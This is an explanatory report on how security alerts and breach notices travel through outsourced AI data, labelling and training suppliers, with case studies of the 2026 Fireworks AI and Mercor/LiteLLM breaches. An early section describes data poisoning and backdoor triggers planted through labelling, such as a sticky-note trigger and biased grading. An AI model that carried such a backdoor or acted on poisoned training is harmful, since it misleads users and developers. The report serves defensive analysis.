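# Security reporting when AI training and data work is outsourced: what falls outside it, and who must tell whom

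## How AI training and data work is outsourced, and what counts as a security alert

Companies that develop AI models outsource much of the work. Outside firms gather data, write and grade the examples a model learns from, rent out the computers it trains on, and test the finished model for faults, and many of them hire subcontractors. These firms come to hold things worth stealing or tampering with: users' conversations, answers from unreleased models, credentials (the keys and passwords that let a person or program into a system), and sometimes model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it). Security reporting means telling the right people when something happens to any of these. Internal procedures cover this within a single company, but when several companies are involved, it depends on who noticed the problem, what laws and contracts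 require them to pass on, and whether the message reaches someone who can act.

The developer is the organisation that commissions a model and is responsible for it, even if others do part of the work. A supplier is an outside firm that trains, fine-tunes or hosts models, or collects or labels data, under contract with the developer or another customer. A subcontractor is a firm or person that the supplier hires and that has no contract with the developer.

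For example, a developer building a chatbot for health questions might hire a labelling supplier to have nurses grade 50,000 of the chatbot's answers. The supplier has the software but too few nurses, so it hires a staffing firm to find them. It also rents storage for the developer's files from a cloud company. The files contain real users' questions, the unreleased chatbot's answers and the developer's confidential grading instructions. The developer has a contract only with the supplier and may never have heard of the staffing firm.

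### Which stages developers buy in

The work starts with collecting data. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes those who create data from those who compile it into collections and those who train on it. An organisation that builds a model from its own records can fill all three roles. When data is scraped from across the internet, many separate parties may fill them, and a developer may not know who wrote its training data. That risk can be acceptable when teaching a model ordinary language but unwise when teaching it specialised terms.

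Data labelling is the human work of attaching answers, ratings or categories to data for training or testing a model. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva for the Dutch research group SOMO, counts at least 30 outside companies doing this work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Others, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, run crowdwork platforms that hand out tasks to a large pool of people online. A developer can also order labelling through a cloud company's marketplace. The count is probably too low because it relies on public sources, and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used.

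Developers outsource labelling because they need many people for a short time, and few would want to keep such a workforce on the payroll between projects. Increasingly, they need professionals. The Information describes start-ups that hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering to produce training data.

Training takes more computing power than most organisations own, so they rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, often combines property of the provider and the customer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the provider as supplying the base model and the computers, and the customer as supplying data and expertise. The customer's data therefore ends up on the provider's machines. Specialist firms also sell hosting, which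 means running the finished model so that it can answer requests. Developers buy in testing as well. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at those three developers involved a single outside testing firm.

AI training and data work is generally outsourced because specialisation makes each step cheaper or better, but it also divides responsibility. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between some 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, though they point out that their map misses private deals. Their data show that Scale AI prepares or labels training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which compete with one another. Developers know how much such a supplier can learn about them. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would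 buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google quickly moved to cut ties, reportedly to keep its strategy and data from Meta (Silva).

In March 2020, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security observed in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that developers commonly outsourced data and training for economic reasons. They warned that this exposed developers to data poisoning, in which someone inserts or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Their example was a road-sign reader that works perfectly except that it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. Because they considered such tampering very hard to detect afterwards, they thought it safest for developers to use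 only their own data and models, which few large developers have done. Otherwise, they advised thorough documentation and cryptographic protection along the whole chain. Cryptographic protection reveals changes made to a file after it is sealed, but it does not help if the attacker wrote the labels.

### What each party can see

Every firm in the imagined chain keeps records of its own systems. A plausible division looks like this:

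| Party | What its own records show | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Files it sent, labels it received, use of its own systems by the supplier | Who opened the files once the supplier had them |
| Labelling supplier | Which account opened which task and when; requests to its rented storage, if it has switched logging on | Who is really sitting behind a nurse's account; faults inside the cloud company |
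| Staffing firm | Identity papers, hours, pay, complaints | What an account did on the supplier's platform |
| Cloud company | Activity across its customers; the state of its own machines | Whether the holder of a valid key is entitled to it; whose files these ultimately are |

Suppose a thief steals one nurse's password and uses it to open 4,000 tasks at three in the morning. The supplier's log shows heavy overnight activity on a legitimate account. The staffing firm knows that the nurse is on leave. Together, these facts would almost prove that someone else is using the account, but each company has only one of them. The developer has neither, and sees only that the labels are arriving on schedule.

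Workers also may not know which developer their work is for. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She found Mercor through a recruiter's advertisement on LinkedIn, and the company later offered her work on condition that she passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing model questions and answers. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training. A worker in that position who notices something odd can tell Mercor but has no way of telling the developer.

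Outsourcing can sometimes improve detection. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a service provider may detect an attack sooner than its customers because it can compare events across all of them. For example, a cloud company might spot one intruder trying the same trick on ten accounts. The guidance also tells customers to monitor their providers, including providers' maintenance work on the customer's systems and any odd behaviour by cloud services. This is sensible advice and would catch a supplier misbehaving inside the developer's network, but it would not alert the developer to a thief inside the supplier's network.

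### Alert, incident and notice

A security alert is a signal, from monitoring or from a person, that something may be wrong. The 4,000 tasks opened at night would trigger one if the supplier had set its software to flag them. A security incident is an event that someone has confirmed harms or endangers systems, data or models. A notice is a message to another party about an alert or incident, whether a law or contract requires it or the sender chooses to send it.

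Under the guidance by Nelson and colleagues, an incident includes anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or a system, as well as a violation of law or security policy. An organisation decides that an alert is an incident when the evidence meets criteria it has set for itself. Two firms in the same chain could therefore reach different conclusions from the same log entries, and the firm that holds the log decides first.

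Most legal duties to notify begin after that decision. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives a company responsible for personal data 72 hours, where feasible, from when it becomes "aware" of a breach that may put people at risk to tell the regulator. A time limit like this, together with the event that starts it, is called a reporting clock. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, defines awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may first carry out a short investigation, during which it does not yet count as aware. A supplier that handles the data on the company's behalf must tell the company "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach.

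The company is still legally required to investigate the alert promptly. If it delays and the alert turns out to be real, it may have failed in its duty to notify. But the duty to investigate does not oblige anyone to forward the alert.

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a general cybersecurity law, similarly distinguishes an "incident", which compromises data or services, from a "near miss", which could have done so but was prevented or did not happen. Firms may report near misses to national authorities voluntarily.

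Under these rules, if the supplier's alarm goes off on Monday and the supplier confirms a theft on Thursday, it does not have to tell the developer anything until Thursday. Only the contract can require earlier notice. Nelson and colleagues recommend that supplier contracts cover the disclosure of vulnerabilities and threats as well as incidents. That would include some alerts.

Those three days can matter a good deal. The developer could use them to cancel a credential or hold the week's labels back from training. It may also have the information the supplier needs to explain the alert, such as whether an unfamiliar log-in belonged to one of the developer's own engineers. But potentially adverse events are numerous and many turn out to be harmless, so if a supplier reported all of them to every customer, customers would soon stop reading the reports. A contract can reasonably ask for less,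 for instance any alert that involves the customer's own files or credentials and that the supplier has not explained within a day.

### Three gaps in reporting

Outsourced work can fall outside security reporting in three ways. The first is a detection gap, in which an event harms or endangers the developer's data, model or systems, but nobody in the chain from the developer to the last subcontractor raises an alert. The gap lasts until one of them does or an outsider tells them about the event.

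In the imagined chain, a thief copies the files with the supplier's own storage key. The key is valid, so the cloud company sees an ordinary request. Something similar happened in the October 2026 break-in at the hosting firm Fireworks AI. According to Uber's account, as related in David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials and Uber's alerts never fired. Theft can also go undetected for a long time. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes attackers who took prompts, the text that users send to a model, from three hosting firms.

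Poisoning leaves detection gaps that are harder to close, because there may be no break-in to detect. A nurse with a legitimate account could give top marks to every answer that recommends a particular drug, and the access logs would look normal. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classes poisoning among the attacks that violate no traditional rule of access, since the attacker needs no special privileges. It cites an experiment on a model that set doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, in which malicious samples, at a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half the patients.

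A duty gap arises when a party in the chain has detected an event but no law or contract requires it to tell the party that hired it. Suppose the staffing firm finds the developer's grading instructions circulating in a chat group for job-seekers. The document contains no personal data, so the GDPR's duty to notify does not apply; the EDPB notes that not all security incidents are personal data breaches. The staffing firm's contract with the supplier covers only hours and pay. The firm can therefore ask the group to take the document down and tell nobody else without breaking any obligation. The same gap exists for unconfirmed alerts when a contract covers only confirmed incidents.

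A delivery gap occurs when a required notice arrives after a delay during which the developer could have limited the harm, or goes to someone who cannot act on it. The extreme case is a required notice that is never sent. A notice can be late for the developer even if every sender met its own deadline, because each firm's reporting period can start when it hears from the firm below it, and these periods add up along the chain.

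Suppose the cloud company does warn the supplier about the stolen key, but sends the message to an engineer who left in the spring, and a colleague finds it ten days later. The supplier investigates, then writes to its only contact at the developer, the researcher who signed the contract and has since moved to another team. A researcher could realistically have signed it, since The Information reports that at some AI developers individual teams or researchers often strike their own deals with labelling firms, while at others, such as OpenAI, a central data team manages them. A supplier with several customers also has to work out whose files the thief reached, because the GDPR requires it to report to each customer affected.

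One event can fall into more than one of these gaps, and each gap needs a different remedy. Better logging won't make a staffing firm report an incident it knows about but has no duty to disclose, and a 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed a theft.

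## Fireworks AI, October 2026: one training supplier and three customers

Fireworks AI is an American company that trains and runs AI models for other businesses. A customer can pick a model whose weights are public, fine-tune it on its own data, test it, and pay Fireworks to run it. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Intruders got into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026. Three customers then reported losing data: Uber, the ride-hailing company; Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers; and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents.

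Fireworks told Uber about the intruder three days after finding it. Notion received three notices within a week, each more serious than the last. Cursor says its own monitoring caught the attacker, and it doesn't mention any warning from Fireworks in its public statements.

### The two break-ins

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing internal company credentials. According to David, who summarises the company's first bulletin, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These jobs measure how well a model answers test questions. Customers had stored keys and tokens in the settings, and these can give access to systems outside Fireworks. The company said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests sent to a running model and its answers).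 It published the bulletin on 9 October, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* ("Fireworks AI updates its security incident notice") (杨, 2026).

The other break-in began at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. That company had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder went through it to reach Fireworks's development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

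Fireworks has not publicly named the cloud company, a subcontractor in this chain. It is unclear whether the cloud company warned Fireworks or Fireworks noticed the intruder on its own. A customer that also rented machines from that cloud company could not have learned from Fireworks's public account that it should check them.

On 9 November, a month after the first bulletin, Fireworks published an update covering both the credential break-in of 6 October and the cloud break-in of 24 October. By then it had hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The investigation had found that the credential break-in also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". A customer who read in October that there was no evidence of anyone touching its datasets could therefore learn in November that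 an intruder might have had them for weeks. Fireworks may well have been truthful both times, since "no evidence" three days into an investigation can mean that nobody has finished looking.

"Incomplete models" could mean fragments of a weights file, which a thief could not run, or a full copy saved partway through training, which a thief probably could. The public accounts do not make clear which is meant, and the difference is large for a developer that had paid for the training.

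Fireworks also listed what it believed the intruders had not reached. It does not store payment card numbers. It found no effect on Inference, Training SDK and Nexus, its main products for running and training models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Uber Says Its Drivers' Licenses Were Stolen From an AI Vendor* (2026). 杨 adds that these products by default keep none of the data that passes through them. This protects customers, since an intruder cannot copy what the supplier has not kept, but it does not cover files that customers upload for Fireworks to hold or keys that they leave in a job's settings. Fireworks's repairs suggest the same weakness, since it temporarily switched off the tools customers used to upload and download datasets and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment.

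Fireworks blamed a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a trade known as LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google's security researchers, who describe victims incurring more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Such fraud shows up on a customer's bill, but copying the customer's files adds little or nothing to it, so a company that watched its spending closely could still have missed the theft of its data.

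David notes that Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first got hold of its credentials. Claims Journal reports that the company tied the criminal group to the credential break-in but did not say who was behind the cloud break-in, so it is unclear whether the same people were responsible for both. The same report cites one unnamed person as saying that the cloud break-in involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

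### Uber: a warning two days after the theft

Uber had built a cloud storage area specifically for its supplier's work. It held images of drivers' licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026), which draws on Uber's filings with US states, dates the intrusion to 7 October. The supplier told Uber on 9 October that someone had compromised its credentials. Uber cut its data connections with the supplier and began an investigation, which found on 13 October that the intruder had opened personal information (Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach*, 2026). Uber's notice to the people affected is dated 10 November.

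The size of the breach became public in pieces. On 13 November Bot Mutiny could count only about 7,870 people, from notices in three states. Lazzaroni lists figures for six states, which add up to 16,236, and a nationwide total of 149,346, which Uber gave in a filing that Texas recorded on 13 November. The six state figures therefore covered only about a ninth of the people affected.

Uber's notice does not name the supplier. The news site TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, but other outlets disagree about whether Uber has confirmed this. *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Uber has, while *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026), published on the same day, reports that it has not. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) mentions only a third-party services provider. The supplier was very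 probably Fireworks, because Fireworks found the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October, and Uber's supplier reported stolen internal credentials on 9 October, the day of Fireworks's first bulletin. If it was Fireworks, the dates also show which break-in was responsible, because the cloud break-in came 17 days after the intruder had opened Uber's files.

Uber's own Cloud Security team oversaw the storage, and Uber had set up alerts for it, but none went off. According to Delgado, Uber said this was "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials". When a program requests a file, the storage service checks that the credential is genuine and that its holder may read that file. If both checks pass, the service sends the file and logs the request. The usual alarms go off when a check fails, for instance because someone tries a cancelled key or requests a forbidden folder,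 but here every check passed. Lazzaroni adds that the intruder also used access routes that Uber had already approved for its exchanges with the supplier, so the log entries for the theft would have looked much like those for an ordinary day's work.

Delgado recommends alerts based on behaviour, which fire when a valid credential is used from a new location, reads an unusual volume, or reaches data that the supplier does not normally use. A volume rule would catch a supplier that reads 500 new licences on a normal day and then 100,000 old ones in a night. But AI work is irregular. A supplier may have a good reason to read a whole collection again, such as rerunning a job with a better model, so Uber would have had to accept false alarms or ask the supplier to announce large jobs in advance. A location rule would not have caught an intruder working from the supplier's own machines, and the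 approved routes do not rule that out.

Delgado also suggests deleting stored copies once the work is done. This seems the better measure for licence images, because it limits what someone with a stolen credential can open, even if nobody notices the theft.

Fireworks had found the misuse and begun containing it on 6 October. The intruder opened Uber's files on 7 October, and Fireworks warned Uber two days later. Warning a customer within three days is quick by most standards, but it was too late to prevent the loss. A call on the evening of 6 October might have prevented it, though Fireworks may not have known by then that Uber was at risk. Neither company has said when Fireworks found out.

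On 17 November Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver from Illinois, sued Fireworks in a federal court in Northern California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Former Uber Driver Sues Fireworks AI in Class Action* (2026), he accuses the company of negligence, unjust enrichment and breaking an Illinois law on the use of driving-licence information. That law sets damages of at least $250 per violation. Komorski wants to represent everyone in the United States whose licence details the intruder opened. The court must certify them as a class before the case can go ahead on their behalf.

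The suit names only Fireworks as a defendant. It alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect its credentials adequately. Uber, however, has said that the storage came under its own Cloud Security team. Both may be partly true, since a supplier can fail to protect a credential while the customer is responsible for the alarms. It is unclear how a court would divide the responsibility. Bot Mutiny, writing on 22 November, had reviewed only the complaint and could not say whether Fireworks had replied or a judge had ruled.

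### Cursor: from training data to a tampered extension

Cursor shared data with Fireworks through a storage area and had issued Fireworks a key to it. The area held coding traces, which are records of what users asked Cursor's AI agent to do and how the agent went about it. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was permitted to train models on them. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it and copied the data, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November.

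Programmers use passwords and keys constantly, and a trace can easily record them. Cursor had failed to remove some of them before sharing the data. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers had keys exposed in this way, but the attacker needed only a few that worked. The attacker used credentials from the traces to get into online tools that Cursor used, and from there reached archived source code, some customer support messages, and further credentials that users had sent to the support team.

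The key to the storage area was read-only, which should have limited the damage to copying. The restriction failed because the files contained other keys. A developer that checks which folders a supplier's key can open, but not what is in them, will underestimate the risk.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to replace Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in Cursor's extension marketplace. The replacement was a copy altered to try to give the attacker lasting access to users' computers. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Anthropic had not published the altered copy, and there was no fault in its own product. Cursor says it last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked it.

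The people who downloaded the extension had no dealings with Fireworks, and many had presumably never heard of it. A stolen supplier key had led, in three steps, to a threat to their machines. Cursor alerted them through its blog, by email and inside the product. It also asked the outside services that had issued the exposed credentials to cancel them. This form of notice is useful because those services could act even if users did not read their email.

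It is not publicly known whether or when Fireworks warned Cursor. Cursor says its own monitoring found the activity, but does not say when. Its *Security notice* of 29 October says the company identified the tampered extension that day and does not mention Fireworks. The monitoring may have detected the intruder earlier, or only once the extension appeared. Cursor also does not say whether the copying set off an alarm. If the monitoring caught only the later steps, then at Cursor, much as at Uber, a valid supplier key opened the storage and nobody noticed.

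Cursor says that it deactivated Fireworks's key after becoming aware of the activity, so the key had worked until then. A company that had received a clear message about that key would surely have cancelled it sooner, which suggests that Cursor had no usable warning beforehand. It could still have been sent a vaguer message, or one that went to the wrong person. Greig reports that Fireworks said it had notified all affected customers, but does not say when each was notified. By 10 November, a Fireworks spokesperson was naming Cursor among the customers the company was working with. Fireworks's public bulletin of 9 October had also mentioned exposed keys, but a bulletin on a website reaches only people who go and read it.

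### Notion: three notices in a week

Notion used Fireworks to run AI models inside its product and to sort conversations by type for a feature called Insights, which shows businesses how they use Notion's AI. Notion (2026) has published a timeline of what Fireworks told it.

On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion investigated and found synthetic test data but no customer data. It still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks wrote again to say that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all, and Notion opened another investigation. On 8 November Fireworks confirmed the final set of affected data, which included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. Notion contacted the affected customers on 9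 November. They made up less than 1 per cent of its workspaces, the separate areas where customers keep their documents.

For most affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. That reduces the harm, but a chat's contents can still identify its author, and people sometimes paste passwords into chats. Notion therefore advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any credentials they had typed in.

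Notion worked out who was affected by analysing the data that Fireworks supplied on 8 November. Uber had built the storage that the intruder opened, and took four days after Fireworks' warning to establish that personal information was involved. A developer that keeps the files in its own storage and gives the supplier access can check its own access records, whereas one that uploads the files to the supplier has to wait for the supplier to reconstruct what happened. The drawback for Uber was that it had to secure storage that its supplier could also open.

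### How long each warning took

The dates come from several companies, and the reports that relay them are named where the company's own statement is not the direct source.

| Date (2026) | Event | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials | Fireworks, via David |
| 7 October | Intruder opens Uber's licence data | Uber, via Lazzaroni |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin | 杨 |
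| 9 October | Supplier warns Uber, which cuts the connection | Uber, via Claims Journal |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder accessed personal data | Uber, via Claims Journal |
| 23 October | Security incident at the cloud company hosting Fireworks's research machines | Fireworks, via Greig |
| 24 October | Intruder reaches Fireworks's development machines; Fireworks detects it | 杨 |
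| 29 October | Tampered extension appears in Cursor's marketplace; Cursor publishes a notice | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data | Notion |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved | Notion |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final dataset to Notion | Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks updates its bulletin and notifies customers | Claims Journal |
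| 9 November | Notion contacts its affected customers | Notion |
| 10 November | Uber dates its notice to affected people | Uber, via Claims Journal |
| 13 November | Texas records Uber's total of 149,346 people | Lazzaroni |
| 13 November | Cursor publicly traces its incident to Fireworks | Cursor |

Only Uber's interval is reasonably firm: three days from Fireworks's discovery to the warning, assuming that Fireworks was the supplier. For Cursor and Notion, the answer depends on which break-in exposed their data, and neither company has said. David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three customers' losses. The possible intervals, counted from the day Fireworks detected each break-in, are these:

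| Notice | If the credential break-in was the cause (detected 6 October) | If the cloud break-in was the cause (detected 24 October) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 9 October | 3 days | Impossible: the theft came earlier |
| Cursor, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notion, 2 November: small set of data | 27 days | 9 days |
| Notion, 6 November: possible customer data | 31 days | 13 days |
| Notion, 8 November: final dataset | 33 days | 15 days |

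For Cursor, the closest available end point is 29 October, when it published its own notice. That was 23 days after Fireworks found the credential break-in and five days after it found the cloud break-in. The key seems more likely to have come from the credential break-in, which exposed keys that customers had stored in their evaluation jobs. This is a guess, because an intruder on Fireworks's development machines might also have found keys.

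*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connects Notion's chats with the cloud break-in. If that is right, Notion waited nine days for a first warning and 13 days to hear that its customers might be involved. But Fireworks has said that the credential break-in also exposed some customers' datasets. If Notion's were among them, the waits would have been 27 and 31 days.

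Even the longer figures would not prove that Fireworks withheld anything. They count from the discovery of a break-in, and Fireworks may have needed weeks to learn that Notion's files were involved. A reporting deadline that runs from awareness might not have started until then. The whole interval matters to a customer because the intruder has the files throughout. A contract could have required Fireworks to warn customers as soon as it found an intruder near their data.

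Customers sometimes caused more of the delay than the supplier did. Uber's drivers learned of the theft at least 34 days after it happened, and the supplier accounts for only the first two. Uber took four days to establish that the intruder had opened personal information, and another 28 passed before the date on its notice. Uber presumably spent some of that time working out whose licences were in the storage and which state's rules applied. Notion, which had a far smaller set of data and had already received notices from Fireworks, contacted its customers the day after it received the final dataset.

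### Early and partial, or late and complete

A supplier that has just found an intruder can warn its customers immediately, while it still knows little, or wait until it can tell each one exactly what the intruder took. Fireworks did some of both, and its customers' experiences give some idea of the drawbacks of each choice.

Notion's experience supports warning customers early. The information Fireworks gave it on 2 November was incomplete and turned out to be falsely reassuring, but Notion had still cut the connection by the next morning and deleted its files a day later. If Fireworks had waited for the final dataset, Notion's data would have stayed on Fireworks' systems for several more days. The practical gain was probably small, because Fireworks reports no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. But Notion could not be sure of that at the time, and cutting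 off a supplier whose security has just failed is a reasonable precaution.

But the early warning helped only because Notion did more than it strictly required. Notion had checked the data and found nothing belonging to customers. If it had stopped there, the warning would not have made its customers any safer. Fireworks's first bulletin carried a greater risk that customers would take no further action. A customer that read on 9 October that there was no evidence of access to datasets might reasonably have left its own where they were. The cloud break-in exposed more customer data 15 days later. Nobody could have predicted that, but a customer that knew its datasets were still under investigation would have had a better reason to move them.

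The case for waiting is that a false or exaggerated alarm disrupts services. Notion disabled its Insights feature. Cursor says it temporarily shut down services well beyond what the evidence required, which interrupted some features for its users. If a supplier with 10,000 customers sent them all an urgent message about every suspicious log-in, it would cause such disruption many times over, usually unnecessarily.

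How much a customer needs to know depends on what it has to do. To cancel a key, it only needs to know that the key may be exposed. Replacing a key usually takes little time compared with cleaning up after a theft, and the supplier often cannot do it. Fireworks could delete its copy of the key that Cursor had issued, but only Cursor could make the thief's copy stop working. A supplier therefore gains very little by waiting for a full investigation before it reports a key that may be exposed. But before a company tells members of the public that a thief has their personal data, it needs to know whose data was taken, because a vague message to everyone would frighten many people who had lost nothing. Notion could hardly have sent its affected customers a useful message before it had the dataset of 8 November.

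Early notice would therefore be most useful if the supplier sent it to the customers whose keys or files the intruder could reach, and told them what it had and had not checked. On 6 October the supplier might have written: "Someone has misused our internal credentials. Please replace any keys you have stored in evaluation jobs. We have not yet checked whether your datasets are affected and will write again on Friday." A customer could act on that within the hour, and would know that its datasets might still be affected.

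Cursor had the same problem when it warned its own users. In its notice of 29 October, it named one tampered version of the extension and said it had no evidence that others were affected. In its update of 13 November, it named a second. A user who had installed that version and read only the first notice would have had little reason to check their computer.

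## Mercor, March 2026: a data supplier shared by competing AI developers

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to write and grade training data. In March 2026 it suffered a break-in linked to LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI models. Mercor's customers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a single theft could have exposed how several rivals train their models. Fireworks's three known victims, by contrast, were in different lines of business. Mercor confirmed the breach within days but did not confirm what the attackers took, and most of the figures in the press came from the attackers.

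### What one supplier knows about its customers

Mercor's network has more than 5 million experts, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). A tax lawyer in the network might write a hard question about a merger, a good answer, and criteria for marking the answers of a developer's model. A developer ordering this work has to explain which skills it wants to improve, which mistakes to penalise and what a good answer looks like. Anyone who reads those instructions learns where the developer thinks its model is weak and how it plans to fix those weaknesses.

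The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the secrets at risk as data selection criteria, labelling rules and training strategy. It argues that a competitor can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. That seems right, though such secrets also lose value quickly, and the labelling rules for a model released in spring may be worth little by the following winter.

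Developers accept the risk because a supplier that already knows a thousand cardiologists can start next week. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that AI labs and other businesses draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". (Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of general text.) He presents this as an advantage, and commercially it probably is. But an intruder may need to break in only once to reach several customers' files, depending on how well Mercor separates them, which is not public. TechInformed found in Mercor's help pages that projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, so those companies may also hold copies of a developer's instructions.

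### From a security scanner to Mercor

LiteLLM is an open-source library, so anyone may read its code and use it in their own programs. Programmers usually install it from PyPI, the public index of Python software. The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that a group known as TeamPCP had already compromised.

LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of the automated process that tests and publishes new versions. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses in that process in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). All its steps shared one environment, the credentials for publishing new versions were stored there permanently, and the process fetched the newest version of Trivy instead of one that somebody had checked. The compromised scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM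 directly to PyPI.

These versions searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Computers set to fetch the newest version installed the malicious ones automatically. Mercor has confirmed that the attack affected it. It is unclear how the attackers then reached Mercor's data, but they most likely stole working credentials and logged in with them, as the intruders did at Uber and Cursor.

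An outside company, FutureSearch, raised the alarm. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious code had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated the crash and found the theft. Without the bug, the code might have run unnoticed for much longer.

FutureSearch reported the problem to PyPI and emailed LiteLLM's maintainers. Users also discussed it on LiteLLM's public bug-report page, but hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion, and someone using the owner's account closed it as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled that account. PyPI's separate channel still worked, and 13 users reported the malicious versions through it. A developer with only one way to reach its supplier could face a similar problem, because an intruder who controls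 that channel, such as the supplier's email, can read and delete the warning.

### When it happened and how long it lasted

LiteLLM's maintainers date its compromise to 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, and FutureSearch's updates from that day agree. Several accounts give 27 March instead, including The Next Web's and a summary of the lawsuits by ComplianceHub, a site for compliance professionals. Datadog Security Labs records that the same campaign hit LiteLLM on 24 March and another Python package, telnyx, on 27 March. The mistaken date probably comes from that second attack.

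Sources disagree on how long the malicious files were available before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and puts the first user report at 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, well after the 40 minutes had ended. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI received the reports and quarantined the files. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before the quarantine.

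The difference matters to any company checking whether it was a victim. If the time is counted from the first upload, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. As a precaution, LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check. But a volunteer-contributed search script on the same page stops at 12:44 by default. A company that ran it unchanged could have missed an infected machine and told its customers that it was safe.

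### Who told whom

LiteLLM's maintainers could not write to everyone at risk because they had no full list of users. People can install an open-source library without signing a contract or giving their names. Some users did not know they had LiteLLM because another program had installed it. FutureSearch's infected copy, for example, came through a plug-in. The maintainers therefore published a general notice listing the affected versions and the signs of infection.

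From 24 March, a developer could have asked each of its data suppliers whether they used LiteLLM and had installed it that day, without waiting for them to volunteer the information. This would have taken one email per supplier, but it would not have reached subcontractors the developer didn't know about.

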